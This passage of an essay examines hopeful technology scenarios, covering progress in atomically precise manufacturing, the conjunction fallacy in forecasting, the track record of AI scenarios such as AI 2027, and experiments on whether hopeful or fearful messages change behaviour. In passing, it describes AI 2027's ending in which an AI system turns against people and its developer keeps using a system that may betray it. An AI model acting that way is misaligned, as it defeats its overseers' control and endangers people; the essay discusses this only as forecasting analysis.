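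A year later came Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a roadmap that drew on workshops at three US national laboratories. Drexler helped to lead it, and the participants included Jones. One of its funders was Sun Microsystems, the company Joy had co-founded. The roadmap proposed better microscope tips for placing atoms, software for designing molecular machines, and large DNA frameworks that would hold proteins and other parts in chosen places. It arranged the expected results in three stages:

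- *Horizon I* uses existing methods, such as ribosomes and scanning microscopes, to make sensors, cancer drugs and computer components.
- *Horizon II* adds artificial molecular machines that build things in liquid.
- *Horizon III* moves construction out of liquid and leads to artificial organs, extremely powerful laptops and the removal of greenhouse gases from the air.

The overview puts no dates on the horizons, so it is hard to say whether the field is behind schedule. It is still more practical than the Desert Rose story, because the early stages would be useful even if the last one was never reached. Rintamaki reports that it didn't get funding.

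### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

Two routes to APM remain. The "soft" route uses DNA and proteins that fold and assemble themselves. The "hard" route uses scanning probe microscopes, which can move single atoms with a fine tip. Drexler and Jones told Open Philanthropy they preferred the soft route, though Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build hard ones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about the hard route but thought it would work for only a limited range of materials.

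The hard route has been more surprising. In 2003 a Japanese team removed and replaced single silicon atoms on a surface by mechanical contact, but Rintamaki describes the following years as "a bit of an experimental dark age". Some of the work had moved to private companies. Nanofactory Corporation was already working on Drexler-style nanotechnology in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. The firm, now CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, filed many patents but published no experiments with its molecular tools until August 2025. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), by one of the firm's scientists, describes that first paper, in which tools on a silicon surface carry a single carbon atom with two hydrogens.

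Four months later, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves one sharp tip over a flat sample. The inverted version has a flat silicon chip where the tip would be and many upright molecules on the sample below. Each molecule can serve as a tip that images the chip and as a tool that builds on it, so the operators have a supply of fresh tools and don't have to keep repairing one tip.

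*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes using the microscope to move pairs of carbon atoms onto a silicon chip at 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Each tool is a small cage-shaped molecule that stands on three legs and holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. The team knocked hydrogen atoms off the chip at the target site, which left silicon bonds free, and removed the tool's cap. Then they repeatedly brought the chip and the tool together and pulled them apart, going 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time and taking an image after every step, until the carbon pair moved to the chip. They used a fresh tool to image the result. The team repeated the process to build a chain of carbon atoms.

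These experiments weaken Smalley's case considerably because they form strong carbon bonds at chosen places in a vacuum, without water, enzymes or extra fingers. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on the dispute, notes that Freitas and Merkle co-wrote the main papers, so two of the theory's leading advocates have been testing it. The results all come from one company, and other laboratories should try to repeat them.

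Smalley's argument about control still partly holds. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes how the same tool can either leave its carbon on the chip or pull a silicon atom off the chip. That is useful if the operators can choose which reaction happens, but close to what Smalley predicted if they can't. The list of working reactions has grown since 2003 but is still short.

The process is also slow. Even at one complete operation per minute, it would be 60 million times slower than the rate in *Nanosystems*.

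### DNA, proteins and AI

The soft route has advanced more steadily. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, short strands of DNA fold one long strand into a planned shape. Researchers can attach other molecules at chosen points on it, much as the roadmap proposed. Brevix's newsletter *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026) mentions new rules from the University of Texas at Austin for folding these shapes faster and with fewer failures. Chemists also won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for making molecular machines that rotate or slide when driven by light or chemicals, but these don't yet build other machines.

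AI has changed the outlook most for proteins. Claude's binders and Doudna's enzyme, from the previous section, are the kind of designed protein that Drexler expected nanotechnology to start with. But a protein assembler would have to grip many molecules in turn and join them in a programmed order, whereas a binder grips only one.

For the hard route, AI might help with the question Smalley raised. Software could simulate thousands of pairs of tools and surfaces and pick out the reactions most likely to work, far faster than researchers could try each one at 4 kelvin. The company already uses quantum-mechanical calculations to predict how its tools will behave. But if predictions came faster, researchers would soon be waiting for microscopes to test them, much as faster drug discovery leaves researchers waiting for trials. No published evidence yet shows that AI has removed that bottleneck.

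### Forty years later

Drexler was right to start with protein design. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how natural proteins fold, and some despaired of ever designing new ones. He argued that design might be the easier problem, because an engineer can choose a protein that folds predictably, while a scientist has to explain whatever evolution produced. David Baker's laboratory designed a protein with a new shape in 2003, seventeen years before DeepMind's AlphaFold could reliably predict the shapes of natural ones. Drexler was also right that chemistry by position can work without water.

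The timing was badly wrong. *Engines of Creation* quotes a biotechnologist who thought that designing enzymes from scratch might take less than ten or fifteen years, but it took 22. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment. As of late 2026, the most advanced mechanosynthesis makes short chains of carbon. In about 2015, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, said that a powerful form of atomically precise manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Neither condition was met, so their forecast can't be marked wrong, but investors could check little of it.

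Most of the vision has not been demonstrated. Rintamaki divides the path into five steps: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Researchers have taken the first step, and the carbon chains are a start on the second. Nobody has demonstrated the error rate that a factory would need. Drexler hoped for one mistake in a trillion operations. At that rate, if each machine had a billion atoms, only one machine in a thousand would contain a fault. At one mistake in a million, every machine would contain about a thousand faults.

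The best sign of progress would be a tool made by mechanosynthesis that could itself do mechanosynthesis. The cheap goods, the rapid doubling and the worst dangers all depend on that step, and CBN's tools are still made by ordinary chemistry.

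## How far should a detailed hopeful scenario be believed?

If mechanosynthesis never produces tools that can do mechanosynthesis themselves, the cheap goods Drexler describes will never be made, however carefully he worked out everything else. Scenarios about AI usually depend on many such steps. Each extra step makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, but often makes it easier to believe.

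### The conjunction problem

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow this rule. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

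Critics have objected that people may take "probable" to mean something like "believable". This probably explains part of the result, since the share of students who picked the longer statement fell to 56% when they were asked which one to bet on for a chance to win $10. But students made the same mistake in another test that avoided the word and paid real money. They could win $25 if a sequence they picked came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. In that test, 65% picked a six-roll sequence over a five-roll sequence that it contained, apparently because the longer one had a more typical share of green.

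People are especially likely to overestimate the probability of a detailed scenario when one detail seems to help cause another. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second answer. When the man over 55 was someone else in the survey, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to account for about half of the errors, and links of this kind turn a list of events into a scenario.

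Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, giving an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations, giving an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high. Many of the 115 participants had used scenarios in their work. The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each person saw only one version, so the first group had no reason to read the question as "a suspension without an invasion".

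Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate the chance that a cause and its effect will both occur, they start by asking how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a diplomatic break, and that high probability raises the estimate for the two events together.

Some of this response is reasonable. In a similar experiment with 245 students, those who read about a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America gave it a 2.2% chance on average, while those who read about a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood gave it 3.1%. A reader who hadn't thought of earthquakes has learned another way a flood could happen, and should now think floods more likely. The mistake is to give the extra confidence to the story instead of to floods in general. Similarly, a well-argued scenario about AI and medicine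 might rightly make a reader more hopeful about medicine, but the particular story, with its dates, companies and treatments, is still unlikely.

### Ten steps, and ways around them

Suppose a scenario has ten necessary steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole scenario then has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step, the figure is about 11%. Someone who reads about the steps one at a time will find each one likely and can easily miss that the whole scenario is unlikely.

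The calculation assumes there is only one route to the goal. The table shows how the result changes when there are other routes or backups, assuming that each succeeds or fails independently.

| | Each step at 90% | Each step at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One route of ten steps | 35% | 11% |
| Three routes that share their first five steps | 55% | 23% |
| Three entirely separate routes | 72% | 29% |
| One route, with an equally good backup for every step | 90% | 66% |

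Backups for each step help far more than whole alternative routes, because a single failure no longer ruins the rest. In the earlier example of AI assistants with a legal duty to their users, if parliament failed to pass the law, insurers could do some of what it was meant to do. But real backups are rarely independent. A lobbying campaign that defeated the law might also persuade the insurers, so these figures are too optimistic.

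A pessimist can misuse the same arithmetic by treating every step as necessary. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecasting system gives a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Its stated reason is a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements", beginning with the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and fifty years of failed vaccine research. But cleaner indoor air could reduce infections from many of these viruses without a vaccine for any of them. The system's research did cover air cleaning, and 7% may be right. Still, it is worth checking which items on such a list the goal doesn't require.

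In the estimates for *AI 2040*, most of the chance of a great future comes from routes that its authors think are worse than the one they recommend. They put the chance of that route, a slowdown agreed with China called Plan A, at 3–15%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future if it happens, which implies a 1–6% chance of reaching a great future this way. Using the middle of each range, the five variants that Lifland scored add up to about an 18% chance, of which Plan A contributes about 4 percentage points. This total is rough because it combines Lifland's own estimates with a range from five authors.

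### When experts imagine too many futures

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts for two decades, found that scenario exercises could damage their judgement. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experts who gave probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes, such as Canada staying together or breaking up. As they imagined in detail how each outcome could come about, one after another came to seem more likely, until their probabilities added up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

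The effect was strongest among the experts who usually forecast best, whom Tetlock called "foxes" because they draw on many ideas. He called those who rely on one big idea "hedgehogs". According to Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory requires after events that surprised them, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Foxes learn better from events because they change their minds more readily, but in the scenario exercises they also changed their minds readily in response to things they had only imagined.

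Someone who reads a single hopeful scenario has no total to check, so the inflation is harder to notice. A reader can guard against it by listing the main rival outcomes, including dull ones, and making all the probabilities add up to 100%. This works only if the outcomes exclude one another. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios for 2030, so a reader could consistently give elements of Augmented Growth and elements of Open Frontier probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

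### Testing a plan by writing it out

People who write these texts often reply that they aren't claiming their scenarios are likely. The Foresight Institute describes the two futures in AI Pathways as "plausible given specific conditions", and elsewhere as "not predictions or endorsements". Tversky and Kahneman would accept much of this defence, because they thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way of judging probability.

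The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, written while the team was working on its successor to *AI 2027*, gives the best version of the defence. Supporters of a policy put it through "scenario scrutiny" by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point they ask what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring their own interests for no good reason. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

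The team found a gap in its own plan by writing it out in detail. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. But each government would have a reason to keep training models in secret and would know that the other did too. To stay in the agreement, each would need to be able to check what the other's data centres were doing. Much of the technology for that didn't exist, and by the time of the pause it would be too late to start inventing it. So the team added an emergency programme to develop it earlier in the story, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. The exercise changed what the team thought governments should do now.

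Liability, which Anthony Aguirre recommends as part of the Tool AI route, does less well in the same test. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous system is used inside the company that built it, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the company has to choose between trusting a system that may betray it and losing its lead. The AI Futures Project can't see how the threat of a lawsuit would settle that choice, though it accepts that liability might prevent other harms, such as misuse by customers. A supporter of Tool AI could reply that a strict enough law would have stopped the company from building the system, but that law would have to cover systems before anyone sells them, which is more specific than "make developers liable".

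Detail also gives outsiders something to correct. Under the Foresight Institute's announcement of AI Pathways, one reader went through the d/acc scenario item by item, objecting that local container farms would be very inefficient if they relied on artificial light and that batteries cost far too much to store several days' power. A promise of "resilient local food and energy" would have been too vague for these objections. In another exchange there, about Tool AI, the reader had found almost no support for banning AI agents in surveys of two online forums. The reply was that the experts consulted mostly saw Tool AI as an interim arrangement, which would leave people free to develop AGI later. That made the scenario less ambitious but more believable, because keeping AI limited for ten years takes fewer steps than keeping it limited for ever.

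The AI Futures Project recognises that writing a detailed scenario has drawbacks. Writers may grow more confident while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over, or may become too attached to the one path they wrote down. The team compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which a client should insist on seeing but shouldn't treat as sufficient reason to award the contract. A commenter on the post adds that leaders don't always follow their country's interests, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could greatly change American AI policy. That is a fair criticism of asking only about incentives, since even the step that looks safest may depend on a president behaving sensibly.

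Writing out the steps can also reveal a gap the author cannot fill. One contestant in the 2022 worldbuilding contest called the fast, well-handled arrival of AGI in their story contrived. The rules forced every entrant to assume something similar, but the admission was still useful because it showed readers which step matters most. If that step has a 10% chance and nine others have 90% each, the story has about a 4% chance. Making the other nine certain would raise this only to 10%. A team that wants people to believe its story is therefore working on the wrong part if it spends its time refining descriptions of hospitals and schools in 2045.

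### How have published scenarios done?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, from August 2021, is the best-known success. Written more than a year before ChatGPT came out, it describes companies investing heavily in large language models, a craze for chatbots, and AI assistants becoming common in 2026. Some of its dates were too late. It has AI playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta announced a program that played at a strong human level in 2022. Its political predictions have been less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than his story suggests.

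This is an impressive record for a text that few people would have believed in 2021. But people still talk about it because it did well. Many others made predictions about AI that year, and few people go back to the ones that failed, so the accuracy of one famous scenario is weak evidence of how far to trust the next one.

*AI 2027* forecast faster progress than has occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. Its authors' latest estimate is that progress has run at 75% of the forecast speed. At that rate, AI would overtake the best programmers after 31 months, in November 2027. At 65%, their figure for 2025 alone, it would do so in about March 2028.

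Kokotajlo's own expectations have moved more than that. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that his median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Such a large shift may be reasonable, since new evidence arrives quickly, but readers should allow for at least that much error in either direction for any date in a scenario.

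So far, events have mainly tested the technical part of *AI 2027*. Its hopeful and grim endings split in the autumn of 2027, when the leading company decides whether to slow down. Events up to late 2026 do not show which ending is closer to the truth, or whether either is close.

The 2022 contest should provide a larger test of hopeful writing. Its rules required the 20 finalists to write about 300 dated entries between them, covering 2022 to 2026. Nobody seems to have published a systematic grading of these entries, though it would be fairly easy. Correct entries for the first year or two would deserve little credit, because anyone can extend a trend by a few months. Those for 2025 and 2026 would be more informative.

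Digital Nations, in which Tonga becomes the first digital nation, shows how hard it could be to grade a scenario's accuracy. A generous judge would credit the story with anticipating Tuvalu's real plan. A strict judge would object that it named the wrong country and made digital persons the pioneers of such nations, when Tuvalu's plan involved none. A scenario may predict the general outcome correctly but get nearly every step wrong, because similar outcomes can come about in different ways.

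### What the forecasters expect

AI Pathways has a better way of checking its claims, because the Metaculus questions about its milestones have definite answers. The Foresight Institute says the questions stay open until 2030, so they can't yet show whether either scenario is accurate. A $5,000 prize, which closed in November 2025, went to the eight people with the most insightful comments. This was a sensible way to attract criticism, but it rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts.

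In another Metaculus question, forecasters predict when somebody will publicly announce the first general AI system. Their forecasts bear on the assumption behind Tool AI that people will still be using controllable and often narrow systems in 2035.

| Metaculus question | Median in June 2026 | Median in July 2026 | Middle half of the forecast in July | Forecasters in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
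| First weakly general AI | June 2028 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI | February 2033 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

As of July, Metaculus forecasters gave only about a one in four chance that nobody would have announced general AI by October 2036. The chance of a Tool AI world could be different, because it also depends on what people let AI systems do, while the forecast covers only what the systems can do. A government could allow a general system to answer questions but forbid it to act alone. If the forecast is right, a Tool AI world will probably require people to restrain general systems that already exist.

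By the same measure, the contest's 2040 deadline for AGI looks rather late. The contestant who found a fast and well-handled arrival contrived would now have less reason to doubt the speed, but it is as much of an assumption as it was in 2022 that the arrival would be handled well.

These forecasts also call for some caution. In the June copy of the Metaculus questions, the median date for general AI was February 2033, so it moved by more than two years in about a month. In an earlier contest on AI progress, the site's combined forecast only narrowly beat chance, according to Open Philanthropy's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Nearly 2,000 forecasters are a useful check on one author's enthusiasm, but they read much the same news, so their errors probably don't cancel out.

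### Do hopeful scenarios err more than grim ones?

Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make a plan's success look more likely than its failure, even when the two are equally probable. Success is a single story made of likely steps, whereas failure can happen in many ways that each look unlikely. In a ten-step scenario where each step has a 90% chance of success, the chance of failing at the first step is 10%, at the second 9%, and so on down to about 4% at the last. These add up to a 65% chance of failure, but success, at 35%, is still the most likely single story, so a writer who looks for the most likely story will describe success.

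However, a grim scenario can also depend on a long chain of events. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* needs an AI system to turn against people, a company to keep using it despite warnings, and everyone else's defences to stay weak, the last of which Vitalik Buterin disputed. Counting steps can't settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about AI, because they disagree about what would happen by default, and that determines whether the good or the bad outcome needs more steps.

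Hopeful and grim stories also tend to share their technology. Desert Rose, the small firm that cleans up heavy metals, and the grey goo that consumes the living world both needed machines that could build things from molecules and copy themselves. Forty years later nobody has such machines, so neither has arrived. If AI progress keeps running behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, both of its endings will be late by the same amount. Errors like these come from misjudging how fast technology will develop, and they look the same in hopeful and grim stories.

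There is still too little evidence to say whether hopeful scenarios err more than grim ones. A fair comparison would need many scenarios of both kinds, chosen before anyone knew how they had turned out. The two scenarios that people have checked most closely share an author, who is better known for his warnings than for his hopes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews a large tournament on existential risk, also leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term catastrophe. Its authors expect to learn more when the questions for 2030 resolve.

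## Does picturing a good future change what people do?

An unlikely scenario may still be useful if it moves people to work for something better. Institutes that publish hopeful scenarios often argue that people cannot build what they cannot imagine, and that constant gloom paralyses them. Allison Duettmann wanted Existentialhope.com to turn people away from "fatalism in the face of doomsday", and Moore described it as an effort to break a "cycle of pessimism and paralysis". The Future of Life Institute hoped the worlds in its contest would inspire real projects.

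Psychologists can test two claims in this argument. One is that people who picture a good future do more to bring it about than similar people who don't. The other is that people who see frightening futures do less.

Researchers usually report such results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If *d* is 0.3, a random person from the higher-scoring group will outscore a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no effect.

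### Imagining an ideal society

*Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for the first claim. In one experiment, 201 Americans rated how much they wanted to do five things to change their society, such as volunteering or giving money. Some first described their ideal society in writing, while a control group went straight to the questions. The writers averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale and the control group 4.34 (*d* = 0.34). The writers were also less satisfied with their current society (*d* = −0.45) and less inclined to think its institutions were fair (*d* = −0.50). They were no more inclined to escape into daydreams than the control group.

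The control group in that experiment wrote nothing, so the act of writing might explain the difference. In a second experiment, with 197 Americans, the control groups also wrote, describing either an ordinary day or their present society. People who imagined an ideal society still wanted to do more to change the real one than the control groups did.

Combining these experiments with surveys gave a larger effect on willingness to act (*d* = 0.66), but that figure is misleading. The surveys compare people who often think about ideal societies with people who rarely do, and the first group may care more about politics. The experimental figure of 0.34 is a better guide to the effect of imagining an ideal society. Even that figure is based on what people said they wanted to do when asked a few minutes later, and nobody checked whether they did it.

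### Green cities and high-tech cities

Those participants imagined their own ideal society, but readers of a hopeful scenario are given someone else's. Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues therefore gave people a future to imagine in *Greens or space invaders*. Some of the 288 Americans in their larger experiment pictured a city with clean energy, plentiful wildlife and just enough for everyone. Others pictured a city with immense energy supplies, robots that met almost every need, and wealth for all. A third group described an ordinary day. Everyone then rated how likely they were to do each of ten things for the environment over the next year, such as signing a petition.

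The green city raised the average to 4.05, compared with 3.35 for the ordinary day, but the high-tech city left it at 3.27. AI scenarios often resemble the high-tech city, but this was a poor test of them because picturing helpful robots gives people no reason to sign an environmental petition. A smaller experiment by the same team, with 124 people, asked about a general desire to change the world. Scores for the two cities were almost the same (5.13 and 5.08), and neither was reliably different from the score for the ordinary day (4.73).

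In the smaller experiment, people who liked the green city more were also more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental charity. Liking the high-tech city was not linked to giving. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to like a city, and committed environmentalists would probably both like the green one and give to the Sierra Club anyway.

The most useful finding is that the green city motivated people because they thought ordinary people could do more to bring it about. Participants in the larger experiment rated this at 5.12 on a seven-point scale, against 4.43 for the high-tech city. Few people can design a robot, but most can save energy or join a campaign. The researchers add that people tend to expect advanced technology to arrive whatever they do. A reader of Amodei's essay could easily reach the same conclusion, since AI systems do most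 of the work in it. The d/acc scenario gives more readers a role, because a school governor can ask for air filters and a programmer can make software more secure.

### When fantasy takes the place of effort

Gabriele Oettingen, a psychologist at New York University and Hamburg, has spent decades studying the downsides of pleasant daydreams. In one of her earlier studies, students with rosier fantasies about a crush were less likely to start a relationship with that person over the next five months. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) tested whether fantasies cause such failures. They proposed that a fantasy lets people enjoy success in advance, so they don't gather the energy to achieve it.

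In the first of four experiments, 164 women at an American university imagined looking wonderful in high-heeled shoes. Halfway through, the researchers asked about half of them to question the fantasy. Systolic blood pressure, which rises as the body prepares for effort, fell by 1.7 millimetres of mercury among those who went on fantasising and rose by 0.2 among those who questioned the fantasy.

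In the second experiment, 50 students expected to enter an essay contest with a $200 prize. Those who imagined winning felt less energetic than those who imagined things going badly. In the third, students imagined either a perfect week or simply the week ahead. Of the 40 who came back a week later, those who had imagined a perfect week reported accomplishing less. In the fourth, with 80 students, a fantasy lowered blood pressure more when it was about meeting a pressing need, such as thirst.

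The table compares these results with those on ideal societies. All the values of *d* except the first are calculated from the published averages and test results.

| Participants | What they pictured | Measure | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | Their own ideal society | Wish to help change society | +0.34 |
| 288 adults, in three groups | A green city | Intention to help the environment | +0.42 |
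| The same 288 | A high-tech city | Intention to help the environment | −0.05 |
| 164 students | Looking wonderful in high heels | Change in blood pressure | −0.31 |
| 50 students | Winning an essay prize | Feeling energetic | −0.59 |
| 40 students | A perfect week | Accomplishment a week later | −0.64 |

The perfect-week experiment matters most because it followed people outside the laboratory, but its accomplishment score included questions about how disappointed people were and whether the week had gone better or worse than they had imagined. People who had imagined a perfect week would probably give worse answers even if they had got as much done as others. The samples are also small, and the comparison group in the essay experiment had pictured failure, which may have energised them.

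The two lines of research conflict less than they appear to in the table. A person can feel tired of society's faults and want to volunteer while having low blood pressure. The 2018 team also suggests that people who imagine an ideal society automatically compare it with their own, whereas someone who dreams of admiring glances may not compare the dream with anything.

### Mental contrasting

That comparison is the basis of Oettingen's remedy, mental contrasting. People first imagine the future they want, then the main obstacle to it in their present life. A student who wants a good grade might picture getting it, then picture the phone that interrupts every hour of study. Picturing the obstacle shows people that the wish needs effort and where to direct it.

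The order of the contrast matters. In the 2018 experiment with 197 people, those who described an ideal society and then their present one wanted to do more than the control groups, while those who started with the present did not. But contrasting the two worked no better than imagining the ideal society alone, so there is little evidence that it improves on plain utopian thinking.

Oettingen, Mayer and Sevincer (2009) conclude that contrasting gives people the energy to pursue a goal when they expect to succeed. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) describes it as tying commitment closely to those expectations. Someone who contrasts a wish with an obstacle that looks insurmountable should therefore care less about the goal afterwards. This is sensible for a student choosing between careers, but it is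 a problem for anyone promoting an unlikely future. *AI 2040* recommends a plan that its own team thinks is unlikely to happen, and a reader who takes that seriously might give up on it.

Some hopeful scenarios already come close to mental contrasting. In the Foresight Institute's course, participants state a hope first and then its weak points, and backcasting follows the same order. The 2022 contest also asked teams about obstacles, but as problems already solved by 2045. The story of Desert Rose, a small firm with molecular machines, is nearly pure fantasy, as are most of the six visions from Existential Hope Day.

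*AI 2040* describes plenty of obstacles, but it starts from the present, and most of the obstacles are for presidents to remove. In mental contrasting, people think about obstacles to their own wishes. Most readers can't do much about distrust between two governments beyond voting and campaigning.

### Does fear paralyse?

The largest review of the evidence counts against the second claim, that gloom stops people acting. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The experiments compared people who saw a frightening message, often about health, with people who saw a less frightening one or none. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction they recommended (*d* = 0.29). The review found no circumstances in which they backfired.

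Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could act or that acting would help (*d* = 0.43, against 0.21 without such statements). They also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than for lasting changes of habit. Extremely frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples tested this.

*Threatening communication*, a 2013 review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is more sceptical. It included only the six experiments that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could deal with it, and that measured actual behaviour. In those six, a threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond (*d* = 0.31). The larger review found that fear without a remedy has a small benefit and this stricter one found that it has no effect, so neither found the harm that "paralysis" implies.

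However, these experiments mostly tested one message at a time, whereas the institutes complain about years of bad news. That part of their claim remains untested, because researchers can't easily assign people to a decade of gloomy or cheerful news. Unlike smokers, people warned about superintelligence also may not know what to do about the danger.

### Hopeful and alarming messages about climate

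Climate change is a closer parallel to long-run technology, since it unfolds over decades and no individual can solve it. Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, describe very mixed earlier results. In one line of work, pessimistic messages made people more willing to act than optimistic ones did. In another experiment, neither kind had much effect.

In their own experiment, they showed American adults a future in which humanity deals with climate change, one in which it fails, or both, and asked them what they intended to do. Showing people the hopeful future had risks as well as benefits. One risk is that readers mentally argue with it, because it seems unrealistic or they dislike the solutions, and are then put off acting. Some critics of *AI 2040* reacted this way to its growth forecast.

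*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested a more personal approach with 1,654 people, some of whom received a message from an imagined person or child of the future. The messages had no detectable effect on the behaviour the researchers had decided in advance to measure. People who felt better about a future of successful climate action supported climate policy more strongly. But supporters of climate policy would naturally like that future, so this doesn't show that making it more attractive would increase support.

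### Hopeful and alarming messages about AI

The most direct comparison for AI comes from an Oxford master's dissertation. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article saying that future AI could cause a catastrophe, and the fourth was a control. One version of the article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

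The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk the most, with 9% of its readers rating it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read about the subject or discuss it.

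Johanna urges caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter adds that it used one article for each emotion, so something other than the emotion might explain the results. The hopeful article also described efforts to prevent a disaster, which is different from describing a wonderful life in 2045.

That difference seems to matter a lot. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either that AI would help the environment or that it would harm it. The positive message made people more optimistic, but lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. The negative message raised support for regulation. Hope may thus make people want more of whatever they are hopeful about, whether that is safeguards or the technology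 itself. An institute that wants both rapid progress and careful control should find out which kind of hope its scenarios produce.

Other recent studies test either hope or alarm, but not both. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement made people more willing to raise awareness, partly by increasing hope. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that gave people forecasts of transformative AI arriving as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

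Warnings can have larger effects on opinion in some settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. The survey also did not measure whether anyone acted differently afterward.

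Concrete events may persuade people better than predictions. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from AI executives convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The consultancy then replaced the warnings with a simple account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found a sizeable effect. Hopeful messages might work the same way, so the story of a patient cured by an AI-designed drug could be more convincing than a forecast that AI will end most disease.

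No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people act differently after seeing a detailed picture of a good long-run future with AI than after seeing an equally detailed picture of catastrophe. This comparison is the one most needed to test the institutes' argument.

### Has anyone tested the courses and contests?

Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Foresight Institute seems to have published data on whether its contest or course changed what participants did. The Future of Life Institute reports how many people, teams and countries took part in its contest, which shows interest but not whether anyone acted differently afterwards because of it.

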